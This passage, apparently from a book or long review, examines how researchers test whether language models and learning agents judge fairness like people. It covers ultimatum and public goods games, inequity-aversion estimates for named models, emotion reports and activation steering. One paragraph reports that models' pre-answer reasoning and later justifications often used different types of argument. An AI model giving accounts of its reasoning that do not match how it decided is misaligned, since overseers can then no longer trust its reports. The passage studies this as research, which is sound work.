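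A Fehr–Schmidt responder also minds the gap between the players. Let α, her dislike of being behind, be 1, and let β, her dislike of being ahead, be 0.25. If she accepts an offer of s points, where s is below 50, the proposer is ahead by 100 − 2s, so accepting is worth

s − 1 × (100 − 2s) = 3s − 100

If she rejects, she has 40 and the proposer has nothing. She is ahead by 40, which she dislikes a little, so rejecting is worth

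40 − 0.25 × 40 = 30

She accepts only if 3s − 100 is at least 30, so s must be at least 130/3, or about 43.3. Under the normal rules her threshold is about 33.3.

A system that has only learned the usual pattern for such people will keep its threshold near 33. It will accept 35 when refusing would give it 40, and so end up with less than it could have had and less than the proposer gets. Offers of 35 and 42 are enough to separate the three kinds of responder. The money-seeker rejects 35 and accepts 42, the Fehr–Schmidt responder rejects both, and the system repeating the pattern accepts both.

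This works neatly because of the chosen values. With α at one half instead of 1, the Fehr–Schmidt threshold in the altered game is exactly 40, the same as the money-seeker's. Comparing several versions of the game removes the coincidence:

| Responder | Threshold when rejection gives both 0 | Responder 40, proposer 0 | Both 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only money | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| α = 1/2, β = 1/4 | 25 | 40 | 45 |
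| α = 1, β = 1/4 | 33.3 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| Repeats the usual pattern for α = 1 | 33 | 33 | 33 |

The last version also separates two motives that are hard to tell apart in the normal game. Someone who dislikes inequality finds rejection more attractive when it leaves the players equal, so her threshold rises. Someone who rejects offers to hurt a mean proposer has less reason to do so when the proposer will get 40 anyway, so his threshold should fall.

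*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports a test in which the payoff for rejection was 40. Only one of twelve models set its threshold at the level that payoff implied. If a threshold stays at the human value whatever the payoff for rejection, the paper calls it "a memorised boundary". It also warns that an average rejection rate can't distinguish a preference from a failure to respond to the situation at all.

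A threshold that moves correctly is good evidence against simple repetition, but a model could have learned Fehr and Schmidt's formula from a textbook and worked out 43.3 as we just did. It might even have learned how people's behaviour changes, for example that sad or disgusted people reject more low offers. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the language models it tested shifted in the same direction when researchers steered them towards those emotions, and suggests that this may be because the models' training data describes the effect well.

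A tester can make textbook knowledge less useful by disguising the game as, say, a quarrel over a shared allotment, and by including facts that the formula ignores. If the responder did only a tenth of the digging, many people would expect her to be content with far less than 43. The tester also needs to test people on the same versions, because the thresholds in the table are predictions from a formula. If real responders depart from them, a human-like machine should too.

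### Asking for reasons

Even a good match in sensitivity doesn't show how the machine reached its verdicts, so the obvious next step is to ask it. Henselmans and colleagues put 200 ambiguous dilemmas to nine models, identified the type of argument behind each response and raised the standard objections to that type. They expect a facsimile to fail when someone challenges the particular steps of its argument. For example, if a model calls Tom's split unfair because it resembles an employer cheating a labourer, the questioner might ask whether the two cases are alike, given that Tom never hired Dana.

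Most of the models' defences held up well. But a system trained on human argument has also been trained on many replies to objections, so a good defence is weaker evidence of real reasoning than the researchers hope. The scoring also relied on two language models, although people reviewed the cases where the two disagreed about whether a defence had failed.

Their comparison of reasons given before and after the verdict is more informative. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer and then justify the answer to the user. For each model whose reasoning the researchers could compare, the reasoning and the justification used different types of argument on at least 20% of the dilemmas. A judge who decides a case by its consequences and then defends the decision by quoting a rule isn't necessarily lying, but her defence isn't a reliable record of how she decided. People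 often misreport their reasons too, so a mismatch doesn't make a machine unlike us. But researchers who want evidence of how a model reaches its verdicts have to look elsewhere, for instance by changing its internal activity and seeing whether the verdicts change.

### Helping when help becomes expensive

A person's willingness to make sacrifices is another clue to their motives. If a volunteer stops coming to the food bank as soon as the woman he wants to impress moves away, we suspect he never cared much about the food bank. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, including Haas and Leibo, turned this idea into a test for reinforcement learning agents in *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023).

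Two agents live in a simulated orchard with red and yellow fruit. The tall agent can pick and digest any fruit but can't tell the colours apart. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit, can't reach the trees, and succeeds in only 30% of its attempts to pick from shrubs. The researchers counted an act as help when the short agent tried and failed to take a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked it and dropped it, and the short agent then ate it. So that the tall agent had to give up more to help, they put a strip of desert with no food between the red and the yellow fruit.

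They trained three tall agents with a version of Fehr and Schmidt's deduction for being ahead:

reward = own fruit − β × max(own recent fruit − partner's recent fruit, 0)

Agent A had a β of 0.75, B of 0.5 and C of 0.25. The desert was between 0 and 15 units wide during training and up to 20 in the tests, so the agents had to adapt to new costs. Agent A kept helping more than B as the desert widened, and C stopped helping once there was any extra cost.

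A rough calculation makes this unsurprising. Suppose a tall agent is well ahead and gives up c fruits so that its partner gains one. It loses c, but the gap shrinks by c + 1, which saves it β(c + 1). Helping pays as long as

c < β / (1 − β)

This comes to 3 fruits for agent A, 1 for B and a third of a fruit for C. The designers put concern for the partner into the reward, and the experiment shows that the cost test can detect how much they put in. That is a useful check on the method, but it doesn't show that any of the agents had a moral motive.

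Mao and colleagues note that an agent that keeps helping whatever the cost may be inflexible rather than devoted. In animal research, continuing to act after the reward has lost its value is a sign of habit, since an animal acting for a purpose would stop. The researchers propose two criteria: the agent should be relatively insensitive to the cost of helping, and it should respond normally to the cost of morally neutral activities. They hadn't tested the second, and say they can't yet conclude anything about the agents' moral cognition. They think the agents probably wouldn't behave differently if the short agent weren't there.

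Low sensitivity to cost is also a doubtful sign that a machine's judgement is human-like, since people usually care what fairness costs them. In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, people who were ahead would give up only about 53 pence to give a human partner another pound. The settings are too different for an exact comparison, but that figure falls between agents B and C and far below agent A, which looks the most moral on this test but is the least like an average person.

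A fairer test of human-likeness would measure how much people will give up to help others or to punish an unfair division, and whether a machine will give up about as much. It would still test motives rather than judgements, because someone who won't make a sacrifice to share may still think he ought to.

### What each test can rule out

No set of answers can show that a machine's fairness judgement has the same origin as a human's, because systems with different histories can give the same answers. To show that, researchers need to know how the machine came to judge as it does. Ideally, they would also repeat the process with one part removed, much as Debove and colleagues did when they made new partners hard to find.

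For the other three kinds of match, a reasonable standard is that researchers state their prediction before they see the machine's answers, use cases it hasn't met, repeat them in different words and give the same cases to people. They should also name the rival explanation that a pass would exclude, since something else can usually still pass:

| Test | Rival explanation it rules out | What could still pass |
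|---|---|---|
| Compare verdicts with people's, case by case | The machine answers at random | A fixed rule or memorised answers |
| Use cases that break a familiar pattern | It repeats verdicts on well-known cases | A more general pattern learned from text |
| Vary relevant and irrelevant facts separately | It reacts to any change of wording | A learned list of facts that usually matter |
| Bury the relevant fact in ordinary detail | It relies on loaded words and highlighting | Skilled prediction of what people would notice |
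| Change what a rejection pays | It has memorised a threshold | A calculation from a published formula |
| Raise the cost of helping and of a neutral task | It helps from habit or general inflexibility | A concern for others that designers put into the reward |
| Repeat the training without one pressure | That pressure made no difference | A similar history that produced a different process |

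## How language models behave in fairness experiments

Researchers usually study how language models handle fairness by describing an economic game to them and comparing their choices with people's. The broadest recent comparison is Raad Bin Tareaf's *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, which changed the payoff for rejecting an offer in the ultimatum game. In August 2026 he put twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, through five games in 9,115 runs. He calls the set of tests SILICA.

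About three hours before the first run, he published his plan, the human results he would use for comparison and the margins he would allow. He later released the transcripts. But the study is a preprint, and no independent analyst reviewed the code. All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card (the largest has 32 billion parameters), so the results don't show how the leading commercial models behave.

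### What twelve models offered

In SILICA's ultimatum game, two copies of the same model divide 100 points. People offer 40% on average, and Bin Tareaf counted a model as matching them only if its average offer was reliably within five percentage points of that.

| Average offer | Models |
|---|---|
| 60% | Qwen2.5-7B |
| 47–51% | Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen1.5-7B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B |
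| 40% | Qwen2.5-14B |
| 20–22% | Qwen3-8B, Gemma2-9B, R1-Distill-7B |

Only Qwen2.5-14B passed. No model passed the same test in the dictator game, where people give 28% on average.

The seven models that offered about half missed the human average of 40%, but many individual people also offer half. Qwen2.5-14B's average offer barely changed between runs, which implies that it made much the same offer each time, whereas the human average comes from a mixture of different offers.

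### What they accepted

In the version of the game where a rejection pays 40 points, only offers between roughly 30 and 40 can show whether a responder is using a remembered threshold or a calculated one. At first Bin Tareaf's responders faced offers from copies of themselves, and seven of the nine models he checked never received an offer in that range. He therefore replaced the proposers with fixed offers of 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points, with twenty games at each, under both sets of rules.

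The thresholds below are the highest offers that a model usually rejected.

| Model | What happened when rejection paid 40 |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B | It rejected offers up to 37 more than 95% of the time and accepted 40 or more |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Its threshold rose from 33 to 40 |
| Qwen3-14B | Its threshold rose from 25 to 33 |
| Qwen3-32B | It had no threshold under the normal rules and acquired one at 30 |
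| Mistral-7B | Its threshold fell from 50 to 45 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Its threshold fell from 33 to 10 |
| Gemma2-9B, Qwen1.5-7B | Their thresholds stayed put; under the normal rules they rejected almost every offer |
| Qwen3-4B | Its threshold stayed put |
| Qwen3-8B | It accepted every offer under both sets of rules |
| Phi-3-mini, Llama-3.1-8B | They rejected too few offers, and too irregularly, to have a threshold |

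(Bin Tareaf doesn't name the three models whose thresholds stayed put, but only these three remain once the other nine are in their places.)

Several of these models were hardly responding to the game. Qwen3-8B accepted 10 points when it could have had 40 by refusing. Qwen2.5-14B, the only model to match the average human offer, became more willing to accept bad offers when refusing them began to earn points. Qwen3-32B looks more like it was relying on memory, because its new threshold was close to the human one and made it lose points. It accepted offers of 33 and 37 when refusing would have earned 40.

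Bin Tareaf credits only R1-Distill-7B, which had learned to reason before answering, with a correct threshold. The model set its threshold where a responder who wanted only money would. This shows that it responded to the payoffs, but a Fehr–Schmidt responder with α = 1 and β = 1/4 would set a higher threshold, at 43.3 instead of 33.3 in the normal game. On this schedule, she would reject offers up to 33 in the normal game and up to 40 in the altered one, exactly as Qwen2.5-7B did.

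Bin Tareaf says Qwen2.5-7B's threshold moves only part of the way, but a fairness researcher could reasonably call the model the most human-like responder of the twelve. The match may be due to chance, since the schedule has only nine offers. The model also offered 60% as a proposer, whereas the formula never predicts an offer above half.

### Estimates of inequity aversion

Researchers can also estimate a model's α and β from its choices. Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni did this for Gemma-7B, an open-weight model from Google, in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (November 2025). The model divided sums from 2 to 10 in whole numbers, 100 times for each sum. They estimated α from the lowest offer the model accepted more than half the time, and β from its average offer.

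| | Gemma-7B | Typical human estimates they cite |
|---|---|---|
| α, dislike of having less | 0.454 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| β, dislike of having more | 0.542 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

Corazzini and colleagues describe Gemma-7B's fairness as biased towards the other player's benefit, the reverse of the usual human pattern. The bias persisted when they gave the players male or female names, with average offers between 46% and 48%.

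The estimate of α is probably too high, however, because Gemma-7B accepted almost any positive offer. Under the formula, accepting 1 out of 10 is worth 1 − 8α, so a model that accepts it should have an α of at most 1/8. A model with an α of 0.454 would reject even 2 out of 10, because 2 − 6 × 0.454 is about −0.7. Offers from small sums constrain α much less, since accepting 1 out of 4 is compatible with any α up to one half.

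The estimate of β may also be too high, because a proposer can make a generous offer just to avoid rejection. Correcting α would strengthen the reversal, while correcting β would weaken it. β is also higher than α in some estimates for people, so even a firm reversal wouldn't by itself show that the model differs from people.

NBER Working Paper 34919 (2026), by Araujo and Uhlig, also concerns language models in the ultimatum game. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, cite it among experiments that document systematic differences between models in trust, bargaining and cooperation. They then address a problem that affects all these estimates, which is that a model may keep most of the money either because it gives little weight to its partner's payoff or because it mispredicts the result of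 its choice.

Their method, published in October 2026, estimates preferences and errors together. For preferences they use

U = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − q × |gap in payoffs| + v × environmental benefit

where m, v and the size of q add up to 1. If a is zero, the model ignores its partner's payoff, and if q is positive, it dislikes inequality. They divide the total by 10, so a difference of two tokens in payoff counts for at most 0.2.

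For errors, they assume that a model usually picks the option with the higher value but sometimes doesn't. With two options, the core of the rule is

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (value of A − value of B)))

where k measures how precisely the model follows its own preferences. Suppose a selfish option is better by 0.2. A model with k = 5 chooses it 73% of the time, and one with k = 20 chooses it 98% of the time. The first model is generous in about a quarter of its choices without caring about anyone else. The full rule also allows a model to look only one round ahead, discount the future, repeat its last move or answer at random. A program then searches for the preferences and errors that best explain the choices.

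Abels and colleagues applied this to Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each model played three two-player games: a public goods game, a game in which low contributions risk a shared loss, and a game about using up a common resource. The models also each answered fifteen sets of one-off questions, most adapted from research on human preferences.

All three models gave about equal weight to their own payoff and the other person's in the one-off questions, but almost no weight to their partner's payoff in the games. They also kept more in the final round than the preferences estimated from the questions predicted. There were no later rounds to plan for at that point, so poor planning doesn't explain the whole difference. A questionnaire about sharing would have made these models look much more generous than they were in the games.

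The weight on inequality was near zero in both settings. The models may still be averse to inequity, because the formula has one weight for gaps in either direction. A model that disliked having less than its partner but liked having more could also come out near zero. The partners in the games were scripts, and von Schenk and colleagues found that people give almost nothing to a machine whose earnings go to no one. Each game also had only one wording.

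The models could act on a dislike of inequality when instructed to. The average estimate of q in the games was 0.98 out of a possible 1 when the models were prompted to care only about reducing the gap between players, and −0.99 when they were prompted to care only about widening it. A developer could therefore give such a model strong inequity aversion, or its opposite, with a paragraph of instructions.

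### Reciprocity in public goods games

In repeated public goods games, people typically contribute about half of what they have in the first round and less in later ones. Many match what others give, but not quite in full, so contributions gradually fall. Bin Tareaf programmed simple players to behave this way, and their contributions fell from 48% to 7% over ten rounds.

Most of the language models began like people, but their contributions did not fall over time as people's did. In the first round, eight of the eleven models with enough data contributed between 40% and 60%. In the last round, none came close to the human figure of 15%. Seven models ended up giving more than at the start, and three gave the same amount throughout. Only Qwen3-32B's contributions fell, from 15% to zero.

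*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, June 2026) found a similar result with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5B to 32B. It is also a single-author draft, but it covers 360 combinations of model size, wording and other settings. Groups of four received 20 tokens a round for ten rounds, and each token put into the shared pool returned 0.4 tokens to every member. Contributions in the human data fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' average contribution rose at every size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round.

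These models did respond to what others gave. Teo asked models of three sizes how much they would contribute if the others gave a stated average. For every extra token from the others, the 32B model gave 0.47 to 0.70 more, depending on the randomness setting. People who cooperate conditionally give 0.5 to 0.7 more. The 7B model gave 0.25 to 0.34 more, and the 1.5B model gave 0.12 to 0.23 more.

Teo concludes from this combination that the models have a fixed response to this kind of game and don't revise their expectations as it goes on. The models may have a fixed response, but steady contributions don't show that their expectations stay the same. Suppose everyone gives 60% of what the others gave on average in the last round. Starting at 10 tokens, contributions fall to 6 and then to 3.6. If everyone instead gives 4 tokens plus 60% of that average, they respond just as strongly to one another,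 but contributions stay at 10.

Cooperation is easier to sustain when players expect to meet again. The assistant-trained 32B model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had an 80% chance of continuing after each round than when it lasted ten rounds. People tend to give less in the final round, since nobody can repay them afterwards. But when the prompt announced the final round, the model gave its usual amount at all but one randomness setting. The smaller models didn't respond to the length of the game.

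### Equal splits and copied norms

The newest models appear in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, October 2026), which tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. Chen put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. It then made separate test decisions in which it could also keep points for itself. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to the member of its own group minus the points it gave to the member of the other group.

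People favour their own group even when the groups are arbitrary, and earlier studies reported that language models do too. Chen found that the group label mattered much less when models could keep the points they didn't give away. Twelve of the OpenAI models favoured their own group by more than 3 points because of the label alone when they had nothing to lose by giving. Among those twelve, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2 when they could keep the points.

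What an agent had seen others do usually had a larger effect. To measure it, Chen replaced the ten rounds with scripted histories. This table gives the resulting favouritism for five of the models, with the group labels hidden in the test:

| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split equally | Own group favoured the other group | Groups favoured themselves, but this insider was stingy and this outsider generous |
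|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.62 | 0.22 | −8.02 | −7.71 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |

Without a script, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 all split the points evenly, Astra in 590 of 592 replies. But Astra and Sonnet 5.5 stopped doing so once they saw groups favouring themselves. Chen explains that Astra opened with equal splits, so the history it then observed was also equal. Astra copied favouritism when the script showed only that of other agents (4.96), but went back to splitting almost evenly when the script showed only its own past favouritism (0.23).

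Claude Opus 5.5 was the only model that largely refused to favour its own group when everyone else was doing so. It was more willing to copy agents who favoured the other group. Its reluctance to favour its own group therefore looks like a norm it holds fairly firmly under pressure, but it doesn't seem to hold to equality as such that firmly.

These results are good evidence for the part of Leibo and colleagues' theory that explains behaviour by precedent. Recitation of published experiments doesn't easily explain them, because a model repeating the textbook result would favour its own group whatever the script contained. But Chen tested no human participants, so the study can't show whether people would copy their group as readily after the same ten rounds.

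The last column of the table shows the results of a reciprocity test. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models gave more to an outsider who had been generous to them than to a member of their own group who had been stingy. The four smallest, including GPT-4.1 mini, sided with their group. So the stronger models can keep track of who treated them well and let that outweigh the group's habits.

Chen also found that models responded to some facts that Fehr and Schmidt's formula ignores. When a member of an agent's group won a tournament, seven of eight models gave that member 4.8 to 6.4 points less if the member had cheated to win. Most models gave more to the poorer of two strangers, but not consistently enough to count as a general tendency. After ten rounds together, the recipient's wealth made practically no difference in twelve of the fifteen models.

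### Punishment that doesn't raise contributions

Teo cites a gain of about twelve tokens out of twenty in the final round of a public goods game when human players can pay to punish one another. Both public goods studies gave language models the same option at the same price, with a player spending one point to take three from another.

In SILICA, final contributions fell when punishment was available in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by 53% of the sum each player received. The models bought some punishment in a median of 97% of runs. Contributions fell most in the models that spent most on it (the correlation across eleven models was −0.84), while Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never bought any and their contributions stayed the same. Several models already contributed nearly everything without punishment, which left no room for an increase but can't explain a fall.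 Bin Tareaf took his human benchmark for punishment from a single experiment, although many others have found an effect in the same direction.

Teo also looked at who was punished. The middle column shows how much more punishment a player received for each extra token they contributed, so a positive number means generous players were punished more.

| Qwen 2.5 model | Extra punishment per token contributed | Change in final contribution with punishment |
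|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.07 | −0.25 |
| 1.5B | 0.62 | −2.20 |
| 3B | −0.01 | −2.32 |
| 7B | 0.54 | −1.97 |
| 14B | 0.41 | −2.18 |
| 32B | −0.25 | −0.51 |

At three sizes, the models punished high contributors, which gives those players a reason to contribute less. This can't fully explain why contributions fell, because the largest fall came at 3B, where punishment was unrelated to contributions. The 32B model targeted low contributors, as people mostly do, and its contributions fell only slightly. Teo warns that the targeting varied a good deal with the wording. The program that read the models' answers also recorded unreadable ones as zero punishment, so the amounts of punishment are uncertain.

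Some people also punish generous players, and one explanation is that free riders who have been punished are taking revenge. Teo found no sign of revenge in the models. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12 at every model size. The 1.5B and 14B models punished high contributors in the first round, when no agent had yet been punished.

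This is weaker evidence against reciprocity than it may seem, because the agents never learned who had punished them. In Chen's experiments, an agent knew which two members of its own group had taken advantage of it for five rounds. It later divided points between one of them and an uninvolved member of the other group. Fourteen of the fifteen OpenAI models gave the offender practically nothing. However, an agent lost nothing by withholding those points, while an agent in Teo's game must give up a token to punish. The models in Chen's study were also more capable on the whole, so the two results don't contradict each other.

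Chen also tested whether an agent would pay one point to publicly disavow a member of its group who had been caught cheating. As in third-party punishment, the agent had lost nothing itself, but its payment took nothing from the cheat. Between 96% and 100% of agents using fourteen of the OpenAI models paid, as did every agent using Claude Haiku 4.5. Only 12% of agents using Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid, and none using Claude Opus 5.5 did.

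The group's opinion mattered here too. When the rest of the group excused the cheating, the share of agents who paid dropped to 44% with GPT-4.1, 42% with GPT-4o and 8% with o3. A person might also hesitate to criticise someone whom everyone else has forgiven. But if a model's disapproval depends this much on what others have said, the model is a poor safeguard when a group agrees to tolerate unfairness.

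### Which departures recur

In both public goods studies, models' contributions hold steady or rise where people's decline, and punishment does not produce the gain seen in people. SILICA includes models from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral as well as the Qwen family, so the lack of decline isn't peculiar to one developer's models, but it could be peculiar to small models. Teo points to a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which 25 models, including larger commercial ones, stopped cooperating in the last round of games with a known end.

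Another recurring finding is that copies of one model mostly give similar answers. In a group of people, some contribute nothing, some match the others and some give generously whatever happens. Teo tried increasing the randomness of the models' output, but this scattered the answers around one value without producing distinct types of player.

Inequity aversion is less consistent, even within one family of models. Gemma-7B accepted almost any offer, Gemma2-9B refused almost every offer, and Gemma 4 31B gave almost no weight to gaps between players' payoffs. These models are from different generations and were tested in different experiments, so an estimate for one is a poor guide to another.

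The models' behaviour also depends on the prompt. Bin Tareaf compared changes to a prompt's content with changes to its layout alone. Changes of content, such as a new persona or a moral description of the choices, altered behaviour in 56 of 111 comparisons. Changes of layout did so in only 8 of 71, but some of those 8 had drastic effects. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Reversing the order in which the prompt listed the two actions reduced Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Asking Qwen3-8B to reason step by step reduced its cooperation by 99 points.

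Teo called the punishment option "punishment", "deduction", "fee" or "points" without changing what it did. The 14B model's final contributions were 10.70 tokens with "punishment" and 5.92 with "points", but harsher names had no consistent effect across model sizes. Although the amounts varied, final contributions exceeded those in the game without punishment in only one of the sixteen combinations of model size and name, by about half a token.

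Stronger models may be less sensitive to wording, at least in how they treat groups. Chen rewrote the prompt in four ways, and a version in plain prose eliminated the 3.77-point effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini. In the nine stronger models that had learned to favour their group, the effect persisted under every wording. GPT-6 Astra, which had seen only equal splits, showed no favouritism under any wording.

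## What happens inside a language model when it judges fairness

A language model's choice in an economic game doesn't show how the model arrived at it, so researchers have tried to find out in two ways. Some ask a model what it feels at each step and check whether its answers predict its choices. Others change the activity inside the network and see whether the choices change. Two recent studies, one of each kind, seem to disagree. In the first, emotion looks like a main cause of models' choices, while in the second, emotional content makes hardly any difference.

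### Punishment and reported emotion

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people in a version of the third-party punishment game. Two players earn 30 points together, and the first player divides them, either equally or in their own favor, with unequal splits ranging from 16–14 to 20–10. An observer with ten points of her own can then pay to wipe out everything the first player kept, at a price that varies from zero to nine points. The second player's share stays the same either way. The observer rates her emotion after seeing the split and again after deciding, on one scale for pleasantness and another for intensity.

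The main study had 1,017 adults and 4,068 simulated agents, 1,017 on each of four models. Each observer saw all 60 combinations of split and price. Another 142 people took part in follow-ups.

People punished more as the splits became more unequal and less as the price of punishing rose. The models rarely punished an equal split but punished almost any unequal one, and they were about as harsh on 16–14 as on 20–10. They also gave less weight to the price than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini and about 45 times for DeepSeek-R1.

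The models' sudden change at 16–14 looks more like enforcing a rule that the two players should get the same than like disliking being behind. The observer might punish out of that dislike, since she always has fewer points than the first player, but Fehr and Schmidt's formula then predicts a gradual rise. With α = 1 and β = 1/4, she would spend up to 0.9 points to punish an equal split, 1.3 points to punish 16–14 and 2.7 points to punish 20–10. The amount doesn't start at zero because even after an equal split she has ten points and the others have fifteen each.

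Reported emotion predicted punishment better in three of the four models than in people:

| | Released | Correlation between pleasantness of emotion and punishment | Effect of price on punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | −0.19 | −0.29 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | −0.73 | −0.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | May 2025 | −0.62 | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | March 2025 | −0.44 | −0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 | January 2024 | −0.10 | +0.14 |

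A negative number in the last column means a higher price discouraged punishment. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment cost more, and it also reported unpleasant emotions after fair splits, so its reports of emotion mean little.

Liu and colleagues suggest that models are developing as children do, from all-or-nothing reactions towards balancing fairness against cost. Four models are too few to show this, and o3-mini, the closest to people overall, is older than either DeepSeek model. The two closest models were the ones that reason before answering, which may matter more than their age. All four are now several generations old, and newer models may enforce fairness less strictly. In Chen's experiments, no agent using Claude Opus 5.5 would give up even one point to disavow a cheat.

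Each agent also played the part of a human participant, whom its prompt described with details including age, gender and scores on five questionnaires. One measured how strongly the person reacts emotionally, and another how indignant they feel when they see injustice. Agents without these descriptions behaved less like people, so part of the resemblance came from information about human temperament that the researchers had supplied.

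### Whether the report reveals an emotion or creates one

The correlations could arise even if emotion had no effect on punishment. If a model applies the rule "unequal is bad" twice, once to choose an emotion rating and once to decide whether to punish, both answers will change at 16–14, and the rating will predict punishment very well without causing it.

Liu and colleagues therefore ran the same agents without the questions about emotion. The agents punished more when they were asked to report emotions. People did too, and in a group of 76 the questions roughly doubled the odds of punishment. The effect was larger in three of the models than in people, and about the same in o3-mini. The researchers conclude that the models' decisions may come from "an intermediate emotional state" rather than a fixed rule, and they say the experiment rules out an association merely inherited from training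 text.

A simpler explanation is that reporting a feeling adds emotional words to the prompt. Once an agent has written that it feels −70 about a split, it is continuing a text in which somebody is upset about unfairness, and upset people in human writing often do something about it. The agent's report could therefore increase punishment even if the unfair split produced nothing like an emotion. The experiment doesn't rule out that the model learned this link between declared anger and punishment from its training text.

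The researchers included a control for the act of reporting. Another 66 people solved small sums and clicked the answers on the same grid that others used to report their emotions, and this didn't make them punish more. But the researchers give the results of this control only for people. Sums would also be a weak test of the simpler explanation in models, because they contain no emotional words.

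A better test would be to edit the reports. A researcher could let an agent write −70, change it to −10 before the agent decides, and leave everything else alone. If punishment falls, the written number is affecting the decision. If the agent punishes just as often, its decision probably depends on the split itself rather than the report. A second test could ask the agent to rate the feelings of a stranger in an unrelated news story. If that also increased punishment, emotional language would be enough to produce the effect, whether or not it described the agent's own reaction.

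Questions about emotion may affect people differently from models. In the follow-up, people kept punishing more for a few rounds after the questions stopped, which suggests that the questions had changed their mood or their view of the game. A model carries no such mood outside the text. If a researcher deleted the report and everything the agent wrote because of it, the model would return to its state before the question.

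The simpler explanation also affects the comparison between models and people. In the main study, both reported an emotion before deciding, and being asked about emotion increased punishment more in most of the models than in people. It also made the models harsher on slight inequalities and less sensitive to cost, the two main ways they differed from people. Some of the models' strictness may therefore come from the question.

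### Finding features and changing them

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of altruism inside the network. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open-weight model with eight billion parameters, as it played the dictator game.

The model processes a prompt in 32 layers. Its activity at each layer is a list of several thousand numbers, and a single number usually helps represent many unrelated things. To make this activity easier to read, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very large catalogue. Many features have a recognisable subject, so one might be active when a text mentions sadness and another when something is divided in half.

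Zhang and colleagues gave the model two prompts that differed in one word, calling it either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. On average, it gave away 49.1% of $100 when called generous, 22.1% when called selfish, and 46.4% when the prompt used neither word. The researchers selected 2,048 features that differed consistently between the generous and selfish versions, both in the original pair of prompts and in eight reworded pairs. These were fewer than one in 4,000 of the features in the catalogue.

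The researchers then checked which other tasks activated these features. Some were more active on tasks that need several steps of reasoning, such as school maths problems, and others on quick judgements, such as whether a film review is positive. They labelled 328 features "System 2" and 327 "System 1", after the psychological distinction between deliberate and intuitive thinking.

The researchers used activation patching to find out which features affected giving. They first ran the model on the selfish prompt and recorded how active the chosen features were. They then ran it on the generous prompt, but replaced those features' activations with the recorded values and left the prompt and the network's parameters unchanged. If the model then gave less, the features helped cause its giving.

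Overwriting the features tied to reasoning tasks reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point for those tied to quick judgements and 0.6 for an equally large random set of unlabelled features. The two prompts differed by 27 points, so the reasoning features alone could produce more than a third of the difference.

The researchers also sorted features by the words they make the model more likely to write. Changing the features for words such as "split", "equal" or "zero" substantially affected how much the model gave, but changing those for words such as "sad" or "hate" had little effect. About 90% of the emotional features were negative, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that these may have to do with avoiding guilt. Guilt seems unlikely to explain the model's generosity, since changing the emotional features hardly affected it.

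This doesn't directly contradict *Outraged AI*, because a dictator has nothing to be outraged about and the prompts didn't ask about emotions. A model might draw on emotional features when it punishes someone but not when it divides money. Researchers could check this by patching the same kinds of features in the third-party punishment game, with and without an emotion report.

### Whether these features are about fairness

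The features tied to reasoning tasks may simply be about numbers. The model had to answer with an amount of money, and the researchers' list of fairness words includes "50" and "half", while their list of self-interested words includes "0" and "zero". A feature that makes "0" more likely will reduce the gift whether or not it is related to selfishness. Because maths problems are full of quantities, such a feature could easily end up in the reasoning group. The model also answered without writing out any reasoning. Zhang and colleagues warn that their labels are descriptive and don't show that the model thinks as people do.

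Their steering experiments are stronger evidence. Steering means adding something to a model's activity while it processes a prompt. In this case the prompt contained neither "generous" nor "selfish", and the researchers changed the activity at each layer as follows:

new activity = old activity + s × (generous activity − selfish activity)

The part in brackets covers only the features in the two labelled groups. A positive s pushes the model towards the state the generous prompt produced, and a negative s pushes it the other way.

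The researchers had calculated this direction from the dictator game, but it also worked in other games. In the trust game, an investor decides how much of $100 to send to a partner, who receives three times that amount and may send some back. The model invested 16.4% without steering, 43.2% with s = 1 and 2.8% with s = −1. Steering also moved contributions in the public goods game and offers in the ultimatum game in the expected directions. It barely changed the answers to three number puzzles that had nothing to do with sharing, so it wasn't just raising or lowering every number. If the model had memorised a separate answer for each game, a direction taken from one game would probably not have worked so well in the others.

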